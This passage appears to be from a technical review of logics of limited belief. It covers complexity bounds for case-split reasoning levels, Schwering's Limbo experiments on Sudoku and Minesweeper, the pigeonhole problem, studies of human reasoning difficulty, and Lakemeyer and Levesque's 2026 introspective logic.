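If the query doesn't mention the agent's own beliefs, the exponent is only k + 2. The table gives both bounds for a total length of 1,000, ignoring constant factors and assuming a billion steps a second.

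| Level | Steps, any query | Time | Steps, query without beliefs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁹ | 1 second | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| 1 | 2 × 10¹² | 33 minutes | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 46 days | 4 × 10¹² | 67 minutes |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 250 years | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 93 days |

Each further level multiplies the bound by 2,000. To see why, let m be the total length:

1. The KB and query contain at most m atoms with two values each, so the agent has at most 2m assumptions to try at each level.
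2. With k nested splits, it tries at most (2m)ᵏ combinations.
3. For each combination, it applies unit propagation and compares the query's clauses with the results, which takes about m² steps.

Multiplying these gives 2ᵏmᵏ⁺², the smaller bound. Schwering mentions bugs in the extended version of the paper, which contains the proofs. This count still supports the bound for queries without beliefs.

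Most of the work comes from not knowing which atoms to split on. In Schaerf and Cadoli's S-3 entailment, someone chooses a set S of atoms in advance, and considering all their values multiplies the work by only 2^|S|. In the example above, an agent that knew which two atoms to split on would need about four million steps instead of four trillion.

These are upper bounds, and real programs can do far better. A standard encoding of Sudoku has about 15,000 literals. At level 2, this gives a bound of about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps for a query without beliefs, or several years of computation. But the grid has only 81 cells with nine possible values each, so an agent can choose from at most 729 assumptions and about half a million nested pairs of assumptions. Schwering's program Limbo solved whole newspaper puzzles of the hardest grade in 4.1 seconds on average.

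Limbo also saves time by monitoring only two literals in each clause, a technique borrowed from SAT solvers, so it can skip most clauses when an atom gets a value. A compact way of storing literals makes comparing them 24 times faster. If the designer knows that the KB is consistent, Limbo can ignore clauses with no connection to the query.

It does not use clause learning, which greatly improves SAT solvers. If the agent kept every clause it learned, it might believe a conclusion at level 1 that the definition allows only at level 2, and its beliefs would depend on which queries it had answered before.

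### When the caller chooses the level

All these bounds are polynomial as long as k is fixed. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, even for propositional KBs, when k is part of the input and a caller can choose any level for any query. Classical propositional entailment is only coNP-complete, so unless the two classes are equal, deciding whether an agent believes a query at a given level is harder than deciding whether the query follows from the KB.

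Reasoning is hard when the agent has many splits, but fewer than there are atoms, and has to make the best use of them. This difficulty seems odd, because the levels were supposed to make reasoning easier, and because belief at a high enough level is the same as entailment. But if the agent has as many splits as atoms, it can split on all of them in any order.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the importance of order with four clauses, written here with atoms:

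- f ∨ g₁ ∨ h
- f ∨ ¬g₁ ∨ h
- ¬f ∨ g₂ ∨ h
- ¬f ∨ ¬g₂ ∨ h

The clauses entail h, and the agent can derive it at level 2 by splitting on f first. If f is false, the first two clauses become g₁ ∨ h and ¬g₁ ∨ h, and a split on g₁ gives h. If f is true, the agent splits on g₂ instead. If the agent starts with g₁ and then splits on f, it has no splits left for g₂, which it needs when f is true.

In this small example, the agent can also succeed by splitting on h and then f, since assuming ¬h leads to a contradiction. For their proof, Chen and colleagues add clauses that do force an order, and a second part to the query that uses up the remaining splits unless the agent makes the required split in time.

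Once the order is controlled, belief can represent the game from the opening section, in which two players take turns fixing the values of atoms. On the first player's turn, the translation lets the agent split on either of two atoms, one representing the choice "true" and the other "false". On the opponent's turn, only one atom is useful to split on, and the agent must succeed for both of its values. The agent believes the query at level k exactly when the first player can force a win.

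In this version of the logic, the agent makes all its splits before it takes the query apart, so both parts of a conjunction have to share them. The proof depends on this, so it does not apply directly to the 2004 logic of Liu and colleagues, where the agent can use different splits for each part. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether their results carry over to D'Agostino's depth-bounded logic.

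The PSPACE result matters for an agent that keeps raising the level until it finds an answer, though a designer who never goes beyond level 2 can ignore it. If the first few levels give no answer, such an agent might do better to pass the classical problem to a full reasoner, unless it needs to know the level at which the answer can be found.

### Is the growing exponent avoidable?

A better algorithm might still reduce the time each level takes. The S-3 bound grows exponentially with the size of S, but the exponent on the length of the KB stays the same. A problem with such a bound is called fixed-parameter tractable. In the bound for case splits, k appears in the exponent of the KB's length, so raising k by one multiplies the bound by a larger factor when the KB is larger.

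Chen and colleagues studied the complexity of the problem when different parts of it are small but not fixed. Their results use specialised complexity classes, each corresponding to a kind of search that must still be done. A term here is an expression, such as "Sally's father", that may have many possible values, and an atom is a term with only two.

| What is small | What the agent still has to search through | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
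|---|---|---|
| The level | Choices of terms to split on, and combinations of their values | No (AW[P]-complete) |
| The level and the number of values | Choices of terms to split on | No (W[P]-complete) |
| The number of terms | Combinations of their values | No (co-W[P]-complete) |
| The number of terms and the number of values | Nothing large | Yes |

Each "no" depends on the assumption that certain complexity classes differ, as most theorists believe. The second row covers propositional KBs, where each atom has two values. Even there, an algorithm probably can't avoid an exponent that grows with the level.

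These are worst cases over all KBs with the given measurements, but a particular KB may have a structure that makes good splits easy to find. Chen and colleagues suggest studying backdoors, which are small sets of atoms that make the rest of a problem easy once they are given values. An agent that knew a backdoor could split on its atoms without searching for them.

### Sudoku and Minesweeper

Schwering used two puzzles to test whether low levels are enough. In both, a simple agent stores the rules and what it can see of the grid in its knowledge base. It then looks for a cell whose contents it can work out at level 0. If it finds none, it tries level 1, and so on up to a set maximum. When it finds such a cell, it adds the result to its knowledge base and starts again.

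For Sudoku, Schwering used eight puzzles from each of three grades on the New York Times website, and 125 from a list of extremely difficult ones called "Top 1465". The table shows the average number of cells per puzzle that the agent filled in at each level.

| Puzzles | Given at the start | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
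| Easy | 38.0 | 42.8 | 0.3 | – | – | – | – | 0.1 s |
| Medium | 24.4 | 49.5 | 6.6 | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.8 s |
| Hard | 24.0 | 44.2 | 11.2 | 1.8 | – | – | – | 4.1 s |
| Top 1465 | 18.0 | 45.1 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 49.5 min |

None of the newspaper puzzles required more than level 2, which fits the hypothesis well. On the harder list, the agent needed level 3 or above for fewer than four cells per puzzle, or about 6% of the empty cells. An agent limited to level 2 would leave more than 6% unfilled, though, because it would stop at the first such cell and also miss the easier cells that depend on it.

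The levels in the table are also lower than those the agent would need to derive the same answers from the original clues alone. The agent stores each result, so a cell it fills in at level 0 may depend on earlier cells that took one or two splits each. The experiment therefore measures how much reasoning the next step takes, and a long series of easy steps can solve a puzzle whose last cell would need a very high level if derived all at once. Storing results is a sensible way for an agent to work, but it is closer to Dalal's system, which keeps intermediate results, than to a single query at level 2.

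Also, a single split in Limbo covers every possible value of a cell, as it did for Sally's father, so an agent that splits on literals might need higher levels.

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers the cells of a grid while trying to avoid hidden mines. Each safe cell reveals how many of its neighbours contain mines, and the agent stores clauses that describe the possible arrangements. When the agent can't identify any cell for certain, it guesses, preferring cells that aren't next to an uncovered one. Schwering ran 1,000 random games for each grid size. The table gives the percentage of games won and the average time per game.

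| Highest level allowed | 8 × 8, 10 mines | 16 × 16, 40 mines | 16 × 30, 99 mines | 32 × 64, 320 mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% (0.01 s) | 46.0% (0.06 s) | 1.4% (0.24 s) | 28.3% (5.08 s) |
| 1 | 87.3% (0.01 s) | 84.9% (0.08 s) | 37.7% (0.43 s) | 69.8% (5.46 s) |
| 2 | 87.8% (0.02 s) | 85.0% (0.10 s) | 39.1% (0.64 s) | 70.0% (5.60 s) |
| 3 | 87.8% (0.07 s) | 85.0% (0.25 s) | 39.1% (4.94 s) | 70.0% (5.90 s) |

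The first split makes a very large difference, especially on the 16 × 30 grid, where mines are densest. A second split adds at most 1.4 percentage points, and a third adds nothing. The agent probably loses the remaining games because it has to guess. A comparison with a full reasoner would have shown whether this is so, but Schwering did not make one.

On the 16 × 30 grid, allowing level 3 made games almost eight times as long but didn't increase the number of wins. A level that doesn't help tends to take the most time, because the agent has to try every combination of splits before giving up. In Sudoku, higher levels are also slow because the rules connect nearly every cell to every other, so Limbo can't save much time by ignoring unrelated clauses.

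Schwering concludes that the hypothesis holds for both games, and the evidence for this is good. Large Sudoku grids are NP-complete and Minesweeper is coNP-complete, so it was not obvious that so few splits would be enough. But people chose these games because they are enjoyable to solve. A newspaper has little reason to print a Sudoku that requires five nested assumptions, and each number in Minesweeper concerns at most eight neighbouring cells. Nobody removes the cases that are too hard from a hospital's KB. Schwering also calls the agent's performance human-level without comparing it with human players, so the tests provide little evidence about how much reasoning people do.

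### A simple problem that needs many levels

Some problems that people find easy need a higher level the larger they are. In the pigeonhole problem, such as the earlier example of an agent that tries to book 11 simultaneous meetings into 10 rooms, the level the agent needs to notice the contradiction rises with the number of meetings and rooms.

Suppose the agent splits on clauses, starting with the clause that lists the possible rooms for the first meeting and considering each room in turn. Each split places one meeting, and unit propagation then removes that room from the other meetings' lists. After eight splits, three meetings and two rooms are left. Every remaining clause has two literals, so unit propagation cannot derive anything more. After the ninth split, two meetings are left with one room, and unit propagation finds the contradiction, so the agent notices the problem at level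 9.

No choice of splits works at level 8. Whatever clause, atom or term the agent splits on, at least one case is compatible with placing a single meeting in a free room. We can add that placement to the case without making the agent's task harder, since extra information never removes a belief. This leaves the same problem with one fewer meeting and one fewer room, so with n rooms the agent needs at least level n − 1. With 10 rooms, even an agent that knows which nine clauses to split on has to go through about 3.6 million cases.

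In the resolution logic, the agent needs at least level 10 to derive the contradiction. If we remove any one clause from the KB, the rest can be true together, so a proof of the contradiction has to use them all. One clause lists ten possible rooms for a meeting. Each resolution step eliminates only one of its literals, so reaching the empty clause takes at least ten rounds.

Haken's theorem that resolution proofs of pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially gives a more general argument, which also covers Dalal's system:

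1. For any fixed level, we can expand a proof in one of these logics into a resolution proof of polynomial length. For example, k nested splits on atoms give at most 2ᵏ branches, and each unit propagation within a branch is a resolution step. Dalal's agent can also store intermediate clauses, but their limited size means that there are only polynomially many.
2. If some fixed level were enough for every number of rooms, all pigeonhole formulas would have resolution proofs of polynomial length.
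3. That would contradict Haken's theorem, so no fixed level is enough.

S-3 entailment does no better. If any atom, such as "meeting 1 is in room 1", is outside S, it can be both true and false. Meeting 1 can then share room 1 with another meeting, so all 11 meetings fit. The agent finds the contradiction only when S contains all 110 atoms.

The argument covers D'Agostino's logic if the agent may split only on atoms or on parts of the stored sentences. It would not cover an agent that could split on sentences such as "at least six of the meetings are in the first five rooms". Counting this way might lower the depth, but someone would have to add suitable sentences to the agent's list of permitted assumptions.

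Most people see immediately that 11 meetings don't fit into 10 rooms, because they count. So a problem that needs a high level may be hard only for a particular kind of reasoner. If an agent will have to book rooms, its designer should give it a procedure for counting instead of a higher level.

### One split or two rounds?

The hypothesis that one or two levels are enough also depends on how a logic measures levels. The garage example takes one case split but two rounds of resolution. For queries that are single clauses, splitting on atoms never requires a higher level than resolution does. To see this, take a resolution proof with k rounds and read it backwards:

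1. Split on the atom that the last step eliminated.
2. In each case, split on the atom that the step before it eliminated, and continue.
3. After at most k nested splits, each branch reaches a stored clause in which every literal is either false or part of the query. Unit propagation removes the false ones, and what is left is enough for the query.

In the garage example, the last resolution step eliminates q, "Bob took the car". If q is true, ¬q ∨ r gives r. If q is false, p ∨ q gives p, and ¬p ∨ r then gives r. Unit propagation derives r in both cases, so the agent needs only one split, on q.

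There is no such limit in the other direction. The chain of 1,023 rules takes ten rounds and no splits, and longer chains take more rounds. The difference also affects Sudoku, where one of the easiest moves is to fill in a cell when the other eight values are excluded. Limbo does this at level 0. In the resolution logic, if the KB contains a clause listing the cell's nine possible values, the agent needs at least eight rounds to remove eight literals from it.

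Schwering's results therefore support using low levels only in logics that don't count unit propagation toward the level. If the level counted rounds of resolution, even an easy newspaper puzzle would require a high level, and worst-case computing time would rise much faster with the level. In LUCI Lab's *Logic and Bounded Rationality* (2026), a collection of workshop abstracts, D'Agostino suggests that there may be no single correct measure of depth. Different measures may suit different contexts, and a measure that predicts computing time need not predict how hard people find a problem.

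### Do people find deeper inferences harder?

*Depth-bounded Reasoning. Volume 1* (D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) uses "the cost of reasoning" for both cognitive and computational effort. If one measure of depth covers both, people should make more mistakes or take longer on deeper inferences.

The best support comes from problems that require people to consider several possibilities. In the psychological theory of mental models, people reason by building models of the situations that fit what they know, and a problem is harder if it requires more than one model. *A New Look to a Classic Issue* reports that secondary-school students solved 89% of problems that needed one model, but only 40% of those that needed several. This fits the idea that reasoning by cases takes effort, although the number of models a problem needs is not the same as the number of nested case splits.

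Other findings conflict with the idea that everything at level 0 is equally easy. Unit propagation lets an agent use both modus ponens and modus tollens (inferring ¬p from ¬q and "if p then q"). *When fast logic meets slow belief* found that people took an average of 4,853 milliseconds on modus tollens problems and 4,445 on modus ponens problems. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. A case-split logic can't represent this difference, because neither inference needs a split.

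The amount of information also affects how hard a problem is for people. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* tested people on comparisons such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Problems with three premises were harder than those with two, and comparisons on two qualities were harder than comparisons on one. The order of the premises made no difference. If an agent stores the rule that "more organized than" is transitive, unit propagation can follow a longer chain of comparisons without raising the level, even though the extra premise evidently made the problems harder for the people in the study.

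Both results suggest that a model of human effort should count some effort for each step as well as for each split. A logic for artificial agents doesn't need to count the steps, because a computer can follow thousands of rules in a moment.

Some researchers have measured the size of a whole proof instead of its depth. *An analytic tableaux model for Deductive Mastermind* (2013) studies a children's game in which players work out a hidden arrangement from earlier guesses and their feedback. The model turns each puzzle into a tree of logical steps, which branches when the feedback leaves more than one possibility, and uses the tree's size to predict difficulty. Thoft and Gierasimczuk, in *Cognitive Complexity of Logical Reasoning in Games*, analyse the same game with resolution and natural deduction. Researchers could therefore use players' results on the same puzzles to compare how well tree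 size, rounds of resolution and nested assumptions predict difficulty.

Small experiments can't settle the question. *JustLogic* (2025), a test designed mainly for language models, also gave deductive problems to 18 people, who answered 73% correctly. Their accuracy did not measurably decline as the proofs got longer, but 18 answers for each length are too few to rule out a substantial decline. *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic* collected more answers per person, with 80 formulas and a limit of 45 seconds per formula, but all eight participants were computer science students who had studied logic.

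A far larger test than these two comes from CORTEX ("The Cost of Reasoning: Theory and Experiments"), an Italian research project. Federica Conte and colleagues used answers from more than 36,000 applicants to university psychology courses to compare the predictions of mental-model theory and depth-bounded logic on 34 propositional problems, 31 problems with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and 11 others. In an abstract for the LUCI Lab workshop in February 2026, Conte promises examples of where the theories succeed and where they fail, but gives no figures. With so many participants, chance should have little effect on the measured difficulty of each problem. It will be harder to separate the effect of depth from the effects of length and wording, since the entrance test was not designed to vary them independently.

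## What a limited reasoner can know about its own beliefs

Studies of human reasoning can suggest which inferences are hard, but an artificial agent also has to decide how much effort to spend on each query. Klassen and colleagues leave that decision out of their logic, whose levels describe what an agent would believe after a given amount of effort. An autonomous agent would need a separate mechanism to choose the amount. If it chooses by reasoning, it needs beliefs about its own beliefs. Before the garage agent spends another minute working out whether the garage is empty, it should believe that it doesn't have the answer yet and leave open whether another minute will produce one.

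Logically omniscient agents never face this choice, because they already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A limited agent's belief about what it would conclude after more reasoning may reveal the conclusion itself. The agent would then have the result of the extra reasoning without doing the computation.

Beliefs about beliefs can also lead to conclusions about the world. In the slides for their paper, Klassen and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher and computer scientist Robert Moore. An older brother is hard to miss, so if it isn't obvious to someone that they have one, they can conclude that they don't. With belief levels, "obvious" can mean "believed at level 0", which the agent can check quickly.

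### From one level to many

A nested belief is a belief about a belief. For example, B₁(p ∧ ¬B₀p) means that at level 1 the agent believes p and believes that it does not believe p at level 0. An agent has positive introspection if, whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it. It has negative introspection if, whenever it does not believe something, it believes that it does not believe it. An agent with both has full introspection.

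Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief did not cover nested beliefs. Konolige published a theory of introspection the same year, but it treated beliefs as stored and derived sentences. Lakemeyer gave the first tractability results for nested beliefs in a logic like Levesque's in *Tractable Meta-Reasoning in Propositional Logics of Belief* (1987), and found that positive introspection could be added without losing efficiency. Lakemeyer and Levesque then addressed full introspection in *A Tractable Knowledge Representation Service with Full Introspection* (1988), and in 1996 Lakemeyer obtained decidability results for a fully introspective first-order logic.

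All these logics describe a single level of belief, comparable to level 0, so the agent can't consider what it would believe after more reasoning. The case-split logic of 2004 had many levels but no nested beliefs. In 2013, Lakemeyer and Levesque combined many levels with nested beliefs in *Decidable Reasoning in a Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection*.

### Does an agent know what more reasoning would bring?

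In the 2013 logic, an agent that believes φ at level 8 also believes at level 0 that it believes φ at level 8. If it does not believe φ at level 8, it believes at level 0 that it does not. In their 2026 paper on introspection, Lakemeyer and Levesque reject this assumption as "much too strong" and replace it.

Schwering kept the 2013 treatment in his 2017 logic, and his definitions avoid a problem that any account of nested belief based on case splits faces. Suppose an agent with no information about Ann splits on whether she took the car, assuming in one case that she did and in the other that she didn't. If it mistook these assumptions for beliefs, it would find in both cases that it knew whether Ann took the car, and would conclude at level 1 that it already knew this. Schwering therefore evaluates inner beliefs against the original setup, without the assumptions.

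He also gives each inner belief as many splits as its own level allows. The problem with assumptions doesn't require this. It also makes level 0 a poor measure of effort, because a program has to search through eight nested splits to find out whether the agent believes at level 0 that it believes φ at level 8.

The 2026 logic builds on the resolution-based levels instead, and Lakemeyer and Levesque designed it to meet these conditions:

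- At level k, the agent knows what it believes about the world at level k and at every lower level, and what it does not.
- If it believes φ at level k, it believes at level k that it will still believe φ at every higher level.
- If it does not believe φ at level k, it has no belief at level k about whether it will believe φ at a higher level.

The last condition fits the agent's situation because φ may be derived in the next round of resolution or never, and the agent can't tell which without carrying out the resolution.

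### How the 2026 logic evaluates a nested belief

As before, Sᵏ(e) is the set of extended worlds left in the agent's state e after k rounds of elimination, and the agent believes at level k whatever all of them support. The new part of the definition gives a value to an inner belief Bⱼφ when the agent considers it at level k:

| Inner level | Bⱼφ counts as true if | Bⱼφ counts as false if |
|---|---|---|
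| j ≤ k | every world in Sʲ(e) supports φ | some world in Sʲ(e) does not support φ |
| j > k | every world in every subset of Sᵏ(e) supports φ | every subset of Sᵏ(e) contains a world that does not support φ |

When j is at most k, the agent has already carried out the j rounds and can look at the result. When j is greater, it knows only that further rounds remove worlds and never add any, so it has to allow for Sʲ(e) being any subset of Sᵏ(e).

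Only two of these subsets matter. One is Sᵏ(e) itself, so Bⱼφ counts as true only if the agent already believes φ at level k. The other is the empty set, which contains no world that fails to support φ, so Bⱼφ never counts as false. An inner belief about a higher level is therefore either true or neither true nor false.

Both kinds of introspection follow from the first row of the table. Its conditions don't depend on which world the agent is considering, so they hold in all the worlds of Sᵏ(e) or in none. If the agent believes φ at level k, then Bₖφ counts as true in all those worlds, and the agent believes Bₖφ. If it does not believe φ at level k, then Bₖφ counts as false in all of them, and the agent believes ¬Bₖφ.

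A delivery robot might have the KB p ∧ (p ⊃ q), where p means "parcel 40 is on shelf two" and q means "parcel 40 goes to Leeds". The KB's clauses are p and ¬p ∨ q, and one round of resolution gives q.

| Sentence | Does the robot believe it at level 0? | At level 1? |
|---|---|---|
| q | no | yes |
| ¬B₀q | yes | yes |
| B₁q | no | yes |
| ¬B₁q | no | no |
| B₁q ∨ ¬B₁q | no | yes |

At level 0, the robot knows that it has not yet concluded q, but it has no belief about whether one round of resolution would be enough to do so. An agent needs this combination to treat further reasoning as an open option.

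In the last row, the robot does not believe B₁q ∨ ¬B₁q at level 0, even though the sentence has the form of a tautology and the robot believes q ∨ ¬q at that level. B₁q is neither true nor false at level 0, so neither side of the disjunction counts as true. Lakemeyer and Levesque explain that the agent is "completely oblivious" about higher levels and treats each mention of a higher-level belief as a separate matter. The robot also fails to believe at level 0 that if it believes q at level 1, it will believe q at level 2, although this is a law of the logic. These gaps would hamper a planner trying to reason that another round will either settle the question or not, and that both outcomes are acceptable.

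Unless k rounds of resolution have produced the empty clause, the agent never rules out believing something later, even a plain contradiction such as p ∧ ¬p, because the "false" entry for higher levels never applies. If they have produced it, Sᵏ(e) has no worlds left, so the agent believes everything at level k, including that it will never believe φ. Lakemeyer and Levesque state the theorem without this exception, but it follows from their definition.

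With three layers of belief, an agent can also be wrong about its own lower levels. At level 0, the robot does not believe B₁q, so B₀B₁q is false. At level 1, it should recognise this. But the definition evaluates every inner belief from the outermost level, and at level 1 it is already settled that B₁q holds. The robot therefore believes B₀B₁q at level 1, wrongly concluding that at level 0 it had predicted its level 1 belief in q. Evaluating the contents of a lower-level belief from that lower level would correct the mistake.

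### Replacing inner beliefs

To find out whether an agent believes a sentence α at level k, a program can remove the inner beliefs one at a time:

1. Find a belief Bⱼφ inside α such that φ itself mentions no beliefs.
2. If j ≤ k, replace Bⱼφ with "true" if the KB gives belief in φ at level j, and with "false" otherwise.
3. If j > k, replace Bⱼφ with "true" if the KB gives belief in φ at level k, and otherwise with a new atom that occurs nowhere else.
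4. Repeat until no inner beliefs remain, then check whether the agent believes the resulting sentence at level k.

Suppose the question is whether the robot believes p ∧ B₁p ∧ ¬B₀q at level 0. It already believes p at level 0, so B₁p becomes "true". It does not believe q at level 0, so B₀q becomes "false". The sentence is now

$$p \wedge \text{true} \wedge \neg\,\text{false},$$

which the robot believes because p is in its KB.

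For B₁q ∨ ¬B₁q at level 0, the robot does not yet believe q, so each occurrence of B₁q gets its own new atom, which gives r ∨ ¬s. The KB contains nothing about r or s, so the answer is no. Using the same atom in both places would give r ∨ ¬r, and the answer would be yes. That might be a better answer, but it would not match the semantics.

The order of replacement matters for sentences with three layers of belief. Replacing the innermost belief first, as above, gives results that match the table of truth conditions. Lakemeyer and Levesque's formal definition starts from the outside and evaluates B₀B₁q as if it stood alone, which gives the result that the robot does not believe B₀B₁q at level 1. This result is more sensible, but it contradicts their semantics, so their theorem that replacement preserves belief needs a correction for such sentences.

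The tractability theorem states that an agent can decide whether it believes α at level k in time polynomial in the size of the KB, under these conditions:

- The KB is in CNF and does not mention the agent's beliefs.
- The level k and the length of α are fixed.

α may contain beliefs nested to any depth. Each replacement removes one belief operator, so a query with five of them takes five replacements and a final check. None of these steps needs more than k rounds of resolution, whatever levels α mentions. A level-0 query about level 8 is as cheap as any other level-0 query of the same length, so levels still limit effort.

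The KB must not mention the agent's beliefs, which excludes the older brother example. The agent can establish at level 0 that it doesn't believe it has an older brother, but to conclude that it has none, it would have to store the rule "if I had an older brother, I would believe it at level 0". Such rules are useful for representing defaults, but they complicate the question of what an agent believes. Given "if I don't believe p, then q" and "if I don't believe q, then p", an agent could reasonably believe q without believing p, or p without believing q.

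The restriction also affects a challenge problem that Klassen and colleagues set, which is to formalise how it might help students to hear that their instructor expects the exam to be easy. A natural answer is that the students learn that each solution lies at a low level, so they can abandon a long calculation and look for a short one. In the 2013 logic, the announcement is useless because the students already know at level 0 what they would believe at each higher level. In the 2026 logic, they can't store it. This is a serious gap in both accounts, because an agent that plans its reasoning would benefit from such hints and from its own experience with similar problems.

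### What happens if beliefs must be consistent

An agent that never rules out believing a contradiction may seem too cautious, especially if its designer has assured it that its KB is consistent. Lakemeyer and Levesque therefore tried a variant in which the agent's state must be consistent, meaning that it contains at least one ordinary world, where no atom is both true and false. Excluding only the empty state would not be enough, because a world where p is both true and false supports p ∧ ¬p. When the agent considers what it might believe at a higher level, it considers only consistent subsets of its state.

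The variant has attractive properties. An agent that believes φ at some level never believes ¬φ at that level or a higher one, and it knows this about itself. But Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that such an agent has to do full logical reasoning at level 0. For any φ and ψ that mention no beliefs,

$$\varphi \text{ entails } \psi \ \text{ exactly when } \ O\varphi \supset B_0\neg B_1\neg\psi \ \text{ is true in every consistent state.}$$

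φ entails ψ exactly when an agent that only believes φ believes at level 0 that it does not believe ¬ψ at level 1.

For the proof, let e be the set of all extended worlds that support φ. This set is the only state in which Oφ is true. Level 1 is above level 0, so the agent believes ¬B₁¬ψ at level 0 exactly when every consistent subset of e contains a world that does not support ¬ψ. If φ is unsatisfiable, it entails everything and no consistent state makes Oφ true, so both sides of the equivalence hold. Suppose from here on that φ is satisfiable.

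Assume first that φ entails ψ:

1. Take any consistent subset of e. It contains an ordinary world w.
2. Since w is in e, φ is true in w, and therefore so is ψ.
3. No atom in w is both true and false, so w does not support ¬ψ.
4. Every consistent subset thus contains a world that does not support ¬ψ, so the agent believes ¬B₁¬ψ at level 0.

Now assume that the agent believes ¬B₁¬ψ at level 0:

1. Take any ordinary world w in which φ is true. It belongs to e, and the set that contains only w is a consistent subset of e.
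2. By assumption, this subset contains a world that does not support ¬ψ. That world can only be w.
3. Since w is ordinary, ψ is true in w.
4. The same holds for every ordinary world in which φ is true, so φ entails ψ.

To account for all the one-world subsets, the agent has to check ψ in every row of the truth table that makes its KB true. In the garage example, it does not believe r, "the garage is empty", until level 2. In the variant, it believes at level 0 that it will not believe ¬r at level 1, and anyone who knows the theorem can infer from this that the KB entails r.

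Limiting the length of queries doesn't help, because entailment is coNP-complete even for one-atom queries, and the query ¬B₁¬r stays the same length as the KB grows. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute what this agent believes at level 0.

A designer can't avoid the problem by supplying only KBs known to be consistent. Adding the same new atom s to each clause of any set F gives a KB that is obviously consistent, because making s true satisfies every clause. This KB entails s exactly when F is unsatisfiable. Deciding what the agent believes about its later beliefs is therefore coNP-hard even for obviously consistent KBs.

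### Which assumption to give up

Lakemeyer and Levesque drop the consistency requirement and return to the original logic, where the agent never rules out a later belief. This restores tractability, but the agent loses the easy conclusions as well as the hard ones. For example, the robot believes at level 0 that parcel 40 is on shelf two, but it can't conclude that it will never believe the opposite, even if it knows that its KB is consistent.

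It seems better to keep the guarantee of consistency and limit how the agent may use it. The replacement procedure could have an extra case that replaces Bⱼφ with "false" if j > k and the agent believes ¬φ at level k. This is correct for a consistent KB, because the agent believes only what the KB entails, and a consistent KB can't entail both φ and ¬φ. The extra check is another level-k query, so the procedure stays polynomial.

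An agent could also reach stronger conclusions by finding a suitable row of the truth table. If the KB and ψ are both true in some row, the KB does not entail ¬ψ, so the agent will never believe ¬ψ at any level. In the garage example, the KB is true in the row where Bob alone took the car and in the row where Ann alone took it, so the agent will never conclude either that Ann took the car or that she didn't. Once it has found both rows, the agent knows that more reasoning won't settle the question and that it should phone Ann. Finding such a row can be hard, but the agent can limit the search, much as Schwering's operator for what an agent considers possible at level k limits how many values the agent may fix.

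These rules would give a planner much of the self-knowledge it needs, with a predictable amount of computation. But they would still need a semantics as clear as the one they modify, and requiring every imagined future state to be consistent can't provide it.

### Knowing that and knowing who

The 2026 results cover only propositional sentences. With quantifiers, an agent can believe that someone took the car without believing of any particular person that they took it. Lakemeyer (1991), in *A Model of Decidable Introspective Reasoning with Quantifying-in*, added this distinction to an earlier logic of limited belief, and levels make it more interesting. Suppose an agent stores three sentences:

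- Someone took the car.
- Ann has the keys.
- If Ann has the keys, she took the car.

At level 0, the reasoner believes that someone took the car but doesn't know who. At level 1, it believes that Ann did, and it should also be able to believe that it didn't know this at level 0.

Lakemeyer and Levesque leave both the semantics and the complexity of such sentences open. Their 2020 first-order logic represents "someone took the car" with an invented name for the unknown person, and the agent then believes that the bearer of this name took the car. A definition of "knowing who" must not count the invented name as an answer. The replacement procedure also needs to change. "The agent believes at level 1 that x took the car" is true for some values of x and false for others, so the program would have to replace it with a condition such as "x is Ann" instead of "true" or "false".

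Schwering's logic can express that an agent knows Sally's father is rich without knowing who he is, and reasoning in it is decidable. But even at level 0, the agent knows what it would believe at level 8.
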